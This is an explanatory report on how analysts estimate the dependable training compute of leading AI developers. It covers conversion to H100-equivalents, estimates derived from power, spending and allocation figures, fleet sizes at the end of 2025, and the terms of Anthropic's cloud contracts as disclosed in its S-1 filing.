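# Estimating which AI developers can secure large training compute, from their investors and cloud contracts

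## What does dependable access to training compute mean?

Training compute is the computing power used to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model, rather than to run it for users. Training a leading model takes tens to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Most developers of these models rent the chips, often from cloud companies that are also their investors and sell competing models. A developer's next large training run therefore depends on contracts, construction schedules and outside funding. No developer publishes a full account of these, so outsiders have to estimate who will have enough compute, and when, from electrical power figures, suppliers' accounts, press reports and satellite images.

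### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The best known are Nvidia's H100 and later Blackwell family. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium respectively. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute whose estimates make up much of the public evidence on this subject. It reports that leaders at most major AI companies want more chips than they can get, so a developer that runs short cannot simply buy more the same month.

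A cluster is a group of chips wired together closely enough to work on one model. Developers use clusters mainly for training, in which the chips adjust a model's internal numbers using a huge body of data, and for inference, in which the chips run the finished model to answer users. Much the same hardware can do both, so training and inference compete for it.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only rated speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how well a real cluster trains a model.

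### Owning, renting and being allocated compute

Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of ability. They own their compute, rent it, or receive an allocation from a parent company.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 have been Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a younger company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. Those four and Meta together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024.

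Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with enormous fleets of chips and use the share their parent company assigns them. The parent's size is a poor guide to that share. Alphabet, Google's parent, has attributed about half of its 2025 machine-learning compute to Google Cloud, which runs some of DeepMind's models for businesses but also rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic. Meta needs a large part of its fleet for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

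SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the main example of a developer that owns its compute, with two large data centres in Memphis called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. But the categories overlap. SpaceXAI is now part of SpaceX, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) groups it with the labs that use a parent company's fleet. SpaceX also agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta has signed contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius in addition to what it owns.

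### How large is a large training run?

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, usually written FLOP, for floating-point operations. To get the total, multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, by the share of that speed the run achieves in practice (its utilisation), and by its length in seconds. Suppose a developer gives 500,000 H100e to one run for 90 days at 35% utilisation. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds:

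500,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations

The largest training run in Epoch AI's public summary is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The example is more than five times as large. At the same utilisation, about 93,000 H100e would match Grok 4 in 90 days. But Grok 4 is only the largest run that outsiders can estimate, and it is no longer recent. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that pace, the largest run would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026, which is close to the example. This projection starts from an uncertain figure, since the Grok 4 estimate rests largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

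The result is proportional to each factor, so an error of a third in the utilisation changes it as much as an error of a third in the chip count. Chips run at roughly half speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer that trained in 16-bit at the same utilisation would get about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations from the same fleet. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used the 16-bit rating to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The figure in the title is for one month of work at a single site.

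Developers can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers will have to use more chips or spread the work over more clusters.

The Colossus 2 data center held about 1.1 million H100e in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capital cost at $35.8 billion and its IT power, the peak electricity drawn by the computers alone, at 946 megawatts. At the same cost and power per H100e, 500,000 H100e would cost about $16 billion and draw about 425 megawatts.

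### From announcement to training run

News about compute deals often doesn't distinguish between capacity that is announced, under contract, running, and available for training. These amounts can differ enormously.

An announced data centre may not have any computing power yet. Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images and permits. Between February and April 2026, it estimated that six American sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, had none: Michigan, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Lordstown, Milam and Shackelford. Meta's Hyperion site also had none in April 2026, though it was projected to reach 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. Other sites have come online, such as Stargate's in Abilene, Texas, which went from zero in June 2025 to about 250,000 H100e that December and about 510,000 the following May.

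A contract is firmer than an announcement, but how firm depends on its terms. According to SpaceX's filing for its share offering, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The training run in the example also takes 90 days, so a developer that got notice on the first day would only just finish.

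Chips also take time to install and switch on after they are sold. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. The delay varies between suppliers and over time. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of that year. A building can also be ready before the developer has chips to put in it. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, wrote before Colossus 2 opened that the site would soon be ready for chips, but that xAI still had to raise the money to buy them.

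Developers use only part of their running capacity for training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If both proportions held in the same year, final runs would get less than a quarter of the fleet, so a run on 500,000 H100e would need a fleet of more than two million. That is above Epoch AI's central estimate for any developer at the end of 2025.

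A developer can raise this share above a quarter for three months by moving chips from other uses, if it accepts slower products or fewer experiments. But the experiments are hard to give up. According to Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, OpenAI stopped scaling the later stages of training partly because going further would have required more experiments than it had the compute or time for, or data that it lacked. A developer cannot move some capacity at all. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and the developer may be unable to use those chips for research, even where it earns money from them.

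### A definition with three parts

Dependable compute is the capacity that a developer has at least a stated probability of having running and free for training on a given date. A usable estimate therefore gives an amount, a date and a probability. If F(t) is the capacity running and free for training on date t, then dependable compute at probability p is the largest x for which Pr[F(t) ≥ x] ≥ p.

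Suppose a hypothetical developer has 300,000 H100e that are certain to remain free for training, and a contract for 400,000 more with a 70% chance of being in service by 1 July. Its dependable compute for that date is 300,000 H100e at 90% probability and 700,000 at 70%. There is a 30% chance that it will have too little compute for the 500,000-H100e run, even though the average of the possible outcomes is 580,000. A real run also needs the capacity to last until the run ends, so an estimate for the starting date alone is too high.

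A developer may not be able to use its whole fleet for one run, because the chips are rarely all in one cluster. Chips exchange results constantly during training, so a run spread over distant sites needs very fast links between them. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025, but its largest site, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 470,000. That was the largest site on Epoch AI's list, and none passed 500,000 until March 2026, so a developer attempting the example run at the end of 2025 would have had to divide it between sites or make it smaller. Anthropic's total also combines Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainiums, which can be added up in H100e but do not readily work together on one run. The biggest sites may also have several tenants. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding software maker Cursor all use Colossus 2.

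### Who wants the estimate, and why it takes inference

Forecasters want to know which companies have dependable access because compute limits how many can stay at the frontier. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* counted only the five companies named above as both having frontier training compute and pursuing artificial general intelligence. It expected Google and OpenAI to still meet both conditions in 2026, and plausibly the other three as well. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario project about the near future of AI, models the owners of compute separately from its users and expects use to concentrate in the leading companies.

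Regulators have a different reason to estimate dependable compute. Several governments attach duties to models whose training exceeds a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set one such threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which fewer than 2,000 H100e would reach in 90 days on the assumptions used above. A great many companies have the means to cross that threshold. If one were set near the frontier, regulators could use estimates of dependable compute to identify, before any training began, the few companies that could cross it.

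Investors hear about compute from the developers themselves. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has presented its compute lead over Anthropic to investors as a selling point. Such claims are useful evidence but also advertising, and the two are hard to separate. The main figure for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and Epoch AI widens its margin of error to allow for possible bias.

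It uses the memo because there is little other evidence. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Of the five, only OpenAI has published its total capacity over several years, and it gave the figures in gigawatts rather than chips. For the others, analysts work from spending, the size of known data centres, or guesses about how a parent company divides up its chips. Training runs are no better documented. Where a developer has released too little information to calculate a language model's training compute directly, Epoch AI has estimated it from the model's benchmark scores.

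## How much computing power do the leading developers have now?

The most recent estimates covering all five leading developers are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI first published them in September 2026. They include all the compute a developer could use for research, training and inference.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
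|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
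| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Chip counts at the Colossus sites |

Each figure is the median from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value for every uncertain input from a range the researchers chose, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. It therefore reflects the researchers' judgement of how wrong each input could be, and some of those judgements rest on little evidence.

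OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is small compared with the uncertainty intervals. If the two estimates are independent and roughly log-normal, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute. Epoch AI is much surer that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and thinks SpaceXAI was probably fifth. For SpaceXAI, the table uses the 635,000 H100e in Epoch AI's methodology rather than the 615,000 in its announcement.

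The OpenAI figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the figure by up to about 25%, but OpenAI could not train on them.

### The power method

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 GW of capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this figure means IT power, the power drawn by the computers themselves, which is what technology companies usually quote. Otherwise the figure would include cooling and other overheads, and IT power would be smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After small adjustments for rounding and for possible errors in OpenAI's count, the median estimate is 1.95 GW of IT power.

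Converting megawatts to chips requires another assumption, because OpenAI has not disclosed its mix of chips. Nearly all of its chips in 2025 were Nvidia's, and it reportedly rents most of them on long contracts. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling shortly before. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s, which need 1,500 watts each, and older A100s, which need 1,000 watts each, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. Epoch AI would then treat 60 of every 100 MW that OpenAI added as H100s.

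The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more work per watt. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore powers about 690 H100e with H100s or 1,210 H100e with GB200s. OpenAI's 1,950 MW would power 1.3 million H100e if it had only H100s and 2.4 million if it had only GB200s. Neither extreme is realistic, since OpenAI already had 0.6 GW before Blackwell chips arrived in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate is equivalent to about 890 H100e per megawatt.

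For Anthropic the same method has weaker inputs. The starting figure of 1.4 GW comes from OpenAI's memo to its investors, so Epoch AI lets the true value range from about 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI also has to guess Anthropic's mix of chips. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 took 52% of the power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt, while Nvidia chips and TPUs took the rest and provided 977. The blended median is 865:

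1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. An error in the power figure would matter more, because the result changes in proportion to it. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet.

### The spending method

Cloud companies price AI chips by the hour, so a developer's bill is another guide to how many it rents:

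H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2024 from its cloud spending, since it has no power figure for that date. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising quickly and the estimate is for a single day, Epoch AI draws a growth curve through the two totals and reads off the annual rate at the turn of the year. Steady exponential growth would give about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that more of the growth came late in 2025, which lowers the rate to $3.58 billion.

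The price is a guess from market rates. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, because it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper Amazon and Google chips. On the other hand, its bill may include more than chip time. Epoch AI settles on $1.95:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,600 H100e

Epoch AI's published median estimate is 209,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The same spending would pay for 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour each, or 163,000 at $2.50.

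### Why OpenAI's two estimates agree

Epoch AI has used both methods to estimate OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Its estimate from reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year is 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The power method gives 1.74 million.

This agreement is useful evidence because the two calculations share few inputs. One depends on watts per chip and the other on dollars per chip-hour, so a mistake in the wattage would not cause a matching mistake in the price. By the power method, OpenAI's fleet grew from 384,000 H100e to 1.74 million during 2025, averaging 0.9 million if growth was exponential or 1.06 million if it was linear. Spread over that many chips for the year, $16.3 billion comes to between $1.75 and $2.07 per H100e-hour. The two results agree because this is an ordinary price.

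The fit is worse for 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion that year on a fleet that grew from about 103,000 H100e to 384,000, which comes to between $3.20 and $3.65 per H100e per hour. That is well above the market rate, which is why the spending method gives a higher figure for the end of 2024, 506,000 H100e. Perhaps OpenAI paid more than the market rate, or part of the bill was for something other than chips, or OpenAI had more chips than its power figure suggests. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly and for a specific date.

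The estimates for 2025 are not completely independent either. If the 1.9 GW included cooling, OpenAI would have had just over a million H100e. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely, partly because the spending method gives a higher number, so it used one estimate to help interpret the other.

Two other documents support the general scale. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified, show total costs of $34 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of that went to Microsoft. This would be a little under $17 billion, near the reported cloud bill, although OpenAI also rented from other companies and some of its payments to Microsoft may not have been for compute. Nvidia's annual report mentions that cloud purchases by "one AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe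 itself, contributed meaningfully to Nvidia's revenue. OpenAI's estimated fleet would be about 13% of the 13 million or more H100e that Nvidia had sold by then.

### The allocation method

For the laboratories inside Google and Meta, Epoch AI estimates the parent company's total number of chips, subtracts those not yet running, and divides up the rest.

Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which TPUs made up 3.7 million and Nvidia chips most of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of this was running, or 3.42 million. About half served Google Cloud, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work and models used 35% of that half and 57% of the internal half:

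(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

3.42 million × 46% ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Only the even split between cloud and internal use comes from Google, and it is unclear whether the company was measuring power, money or computing speed. The other two percentages are guesses, though some evidence limits them. Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and Anthropic's whole inference capacity was likely under a million H100e. Business use of Gemini, Google's main AI model, therefore probably took up less than a million of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the cloud half.

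For the internal half, Epoch AI looks at a line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which mostly covers shared AI research. Alphabet spent $16.76 billion on it in 2025. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, so the two efforts may have been similar in size. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with an even split, which would leave a tenth of the fleet for search, advertising, maps, translation and consumer use of Gemini.

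Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the running compute, or roughly 890,000 H100e, to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and adds about 90,000 for rented compute. The 52% could be anywhere from 33% to 81%, and Epoch AI calls its own figure "vibe-sy". In early 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. But later that year it hired AI researchers at great expense, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the chips that Meta added in 2025 to the lab.

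The intervals in the table are wide because of these guesses. The top of DeepMind's interval is two and a half times the bottom, and Meta's interval is wider. The top of OpenAI's is about 1.75 times the bottom.

### Counting chips at known sites

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two places. Colossus 1 held 200,000 H100-generation chips and 30,000 Blackwells at the end of 2025, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 Blackwells, equivalent to another 278,000 H100e. SpaceX, now publicly traded, has stated many of these counts itself.

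The main uncertainty is when a second batch of 110,000 Blackwells started running at Colossus 2. It was running by April 2026, but Epoch AI's satellite-based model still included only the first batch in January. Epoch AI therefore gives a one-in-three chance that any of the second batch was running on 31 December. Smaller sites and rented chips add about 61,000 H100e, which Epoch AI infers partly from cloud expenses in SpaceX's filing.

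Known sites give a minimum for Anthropic's computing power. The New Carlisle campus belongs to Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic. At the end of 2025 it had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably served Anthropic too. Together the two sites could account for 670,000 H100e, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere. A total above one million is therefore plausible but not established.

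Physical evidence can also mislead when analysts extrapolate from it. Epoch AI used Project Rainier to estimate that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in total, but cut the estimate to 1.4 million when Amazon published its own figures, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). Epoch AI remains least confident in its Trainium estimates and most confident in its Nvidia estimates, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. The lower total is still compatible with its figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic. If Trainium2 made up half of that capacity, Anthropic would have been using about 58% of all Trainium2 chips, which is plausible because it is by far Amazon's largest outside customer for them.

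### The delay between sale and use

The estimates for Google and Meta depend heavily on how long new chips take to start running. Epoch AI starts from the chip suppliers' reported sales and assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. Sales are growing so fast that even a short delay removes a large part of the fleet from the estimate, between 12% and 45% for Google. The delay matters less for OpenAI, which disclosed capacity that was already running, so it affects only the assumed mix of older and newer chips.

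There is little direct evidence on how long the delay is. Chips may spend time in storage, in transit or at a server maker before they reach a data centre, and technical faults can delay a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months, even though the cloud companies had already received the servers.

Using one typical delay for all chips can also give the wrong answer. Suppose 3 million chips have been sold to date, up from 1 million a year ago. If two-thirds of chips start running a year after they are sold and the rest start at once, 1.67 million are running now. An analyst who applied the typical delay of one year to every chip would count only 1 million.

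### The developers' share of world compute

If chips take one quarter to go into service, the five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. If they take two quarters, the estimates for Google and Meta fall, as does the world total, and the five would have had about 5.7 million out of 12 million, or 47%. Either way, the five probably used less than half of the world total. OpenAI alone used between 11% and 15% of it.

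The five American hyperscalers owned most of the world's AI compute. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the five hyperscalers. That share excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be significant, with one estimate putting it at more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. But it is unlikely to involve the millions of chips needed to close the gap.

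The other half or more of the world's compute goes to recommendation systems, smaller AI developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, and scientific uses such as biology. Frontier developers can't easily draw on it, because other customers hold much of it under long-term cloud contracts. Epoch AI thinks buying it out could be very difficult and expensive, though Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows that it can be done.

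### What has changed in 2026

All five developers' fleets have probably changed a lot since the end of 2025. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in the two years before that, so an eleven-month-old figure is likely to be far too low.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic, because it has filed to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This supports some earlier press reports that Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and planned to spend $6 billion in the second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, and reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

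But Anthropic's number of chips has probably grown more slowly than its spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an amended version of the filing, in which Anthropic attributes the quarter's loss largely to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic says this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

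The filing's summary doesn't include a price, but another deal may indicate it. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, from October 2026, for 110,000 chips. If the chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for multi-year contracts in a SemiAnalysis survey of August 2025.

Suppose Anthropic spent roughly $5 billion on short-term compute at $4.50 per H100e-hour and another $5 billion or so on the rest at $1.50. A quarter has about 2,200 hours, so the short-term spending would pay for about 500,000 H100e and the rest for 1.5 million, for an average fleet of about 2 million H100e between July and September. Pricing all of it at $1.50 would give 3 million.

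Adding up known capacity gives a similar answer. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it gained about 280,000 at Colossus 1 and about 200,000 at New Carlisle. That brings the total to about 1.67 million, not counting its part of Colossus 2 or any other new capacity.

Some outside forecasters expected in the spring that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. That looks high for Anthropic. At its 2025 efficiency, 2 million H100e need about 2.3 GW, so Anthropic would have to more than double its capacity within a few months. The forecast is easier to believe for OpenAI. Its compute bill for 2026 will be $50 billion, according to testimony by Greg Brockman, its president, which is about three times what it spent in 2025. If OpenAI reaches 5.5 GW and everything it adds is Blackwell, it will have about 6 million H100e.

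SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but its rental to Anthropic left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Google is renting about another 280,000 from October, and a smaller deal with the start-up Reflection AI reduces SpaceXAI's share further. SpaceX is still adding chips, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. SpaceXAI's compute may therefore fall for a while even though its parent's total keeps growing.

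Google's fleet is growing too. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. That was twice as much as in the previous quarter and more than half the computing power of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Google has not said how much of this will go to DeepMind, and some is for cloud customers such as Anthropic.

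Analysts will soon have to revise the conversion from power to chips as well. Nvidia has started to ship a new generation of chips, Rubin, but had not recorded any sales of it by July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Most of the new Nvidia capacity running in 2026 is therefore still Blackwell, but the Blackwell figure of 1,210 H100e per megawatt may not apply to capacity that opens in 2027.

### How much goes to research and training

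If a developer wants to train a larger model without taking chips away from its customers, it has to use its research and development compute, which it also needs for experiments.

OpenAI split its computing power evenly between research and inference in 2025, which left roughly 870,000 H100 equivalents for research at the end of that year. Research had a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

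Anthropic gives more of its compute to research. According to its share-offering filing, most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research therefore cost more than $4.5 billion in six months. If between half and two-thirds of Anthropic's fleet was already doing research at the end of 2025, research was using about 600,000 to 800,000 H100e.

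On these figures, Anthropic had about 68% as much compute as OpenAI overall, but between 69% and 91% as much for research. The comparison is rough because the research shares come from different periods and measure spending rather than computing power. A dollar spent on research may buy more or fewer chips than a dollar spent on serving customers, particularly when part of the capacity is short-term.

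The evidence on DeepMind is weaker. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's research spending that DeepMind had around a million H100e for research at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepMind uses 40% of Google's compute would put the figure at about 1.4 million. If either is right, DeepMind may have had more research compute than OpenAI, even though the median estimate of its total compute is slightly lower.

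Meta and SpaceXAI have not published a split, and Meta's history shows why cluster size is a poor substitute for one. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it said would train frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 GPUs. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

At the end of 2025, a 90-day run on 500,000 H100e would have taken about 57% of OpenAI's research compute and 63% to 83% of Anthropic's, even if all the chips could have worked together. If Anthropic had about 2 million H100e by the third quarter of 2026 and still gave more than half to research, the same run would have taken less than half of its research compute.

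## What does a compute contract guarantee?

Many of the chips that developers will train on in 2027 and 2028 are not running yet, so estimates for those years have to start from contracts. Press reports usually describe a compute contract by its total value, and their headlines rarely mention the clauses that determine how much capacity the buyer gets and when.

Anthropic's contracts are the easiest to examine because the company had to describe them to investors in a registration statement, known as an S-1, before it sold shares to the public. The first version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November, and some of the contract figures changed between versions. The 17 November version is *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, according to AP's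 *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

### A duty to pay is not a duty to deliver

Large compute contracts often contain a take-or-pay commitment, a promise to pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. If a developer promises to spend at least $10 billion a year with a cloud company but uses only $7 billion of capacity, it still owes the other $3 billion, called a true-up, and gets nothing more for it.

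Suppose the developer needs the full $10 billion of capacity, but the supplier opens its data centre six months late. The minimum doesn't help in this case. The developer may be able to cancel the late part, or claim compensation if the contract provides for it, but neither would give it the chips it needed for a training run in those six months.

A minimum indirectly makes delivery more likely, because the supplier earns little from chips it hasn't handed over and can borrow against the customer's promise to pay. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, argues that Anthropic's promises let other companies finance its data centres. But a supplier that wants to deliver can still be late, and one that trains its own models may want to keep scarce chips for itself. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft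 could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

### Anthropic's three minimums

Anthropic has promised to spend minimum amounts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The table uses the amounts in the 2 November amendment, as given in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The last column converts the average yearly spending into a number of chips at $1.50 per H100e-hour, a typical price for multi-year contracts.

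| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Yearly average | Average capacity at $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5 billion | 1.3 million H100e |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0 billion | 0.8 million H100e |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | 0.5 million H100e |
| Total | $276.2 billion | | about $34 billion | 2.6 million H100e |

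The Google figure was $114.5 billion in the October version. It rose by $6.8 billion within a week, after the two companies had amended their agreement several times. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the Google and Amazon minimums are unchanged in the 10 November amendment. Microsoft's figure is $44.9 billion in both the October version and the 2 November amendment.

Anthropic can't leave these contracts just because it needs less capacity than it expected. It must pay the minimum "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Microsoft supplies capacity in blocks, and Anthropic can also cancel a block that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

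That clause is the clearest remedy for late delivery among the published terms, but it only releases Anthropic from paying. Zinner describes the true-ups owed to Google and Amazon as subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions", which may cover capacity the supplier failed to provide. Published accounts of the filing mention no compensation for delay.

Outsiders can't check the delivery dates either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with its S-1. They include a chip lease and several financing agreements with suppliers, but not the cloud contracts. In the exhibits, Anthropic blacked out the price per pod of chips and the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's funding.

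Contracted capacity can arrive late. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. It isn't known whether any of that capacity was for Anthropic.

### How quickly the money turns into chips

If a contract has a ramp, a period in which capacity and payments build up, spreading its minimum evenly over the term overestimates capacity in the early years. Anthropic's contracts appear to have one. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's table of longer-term obligations lists payments of $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. The table covers the three minimums and other contracts, including chip leases from Broadcom. Yet its 2027 total is less than the $34 billion Anthropic would owe that year under the three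 minimums alone if it paid them evenly. The flat average would therefore overestimate what these contracts supply in 2027.

The price is another source of error. At $1.30 per H100e-hour, the three minimums would buy an average of 3.0 million H100e, and at $2.00 they would buy 1.95 million. Even when the buyer is certain to pay, a minimum in dollars is a poor guide to capacity several years ahead. If chips keep getting cheaper for the same computing power, Anthropic will get far more H100e for its money in 2032 than for the same sum in 2027.

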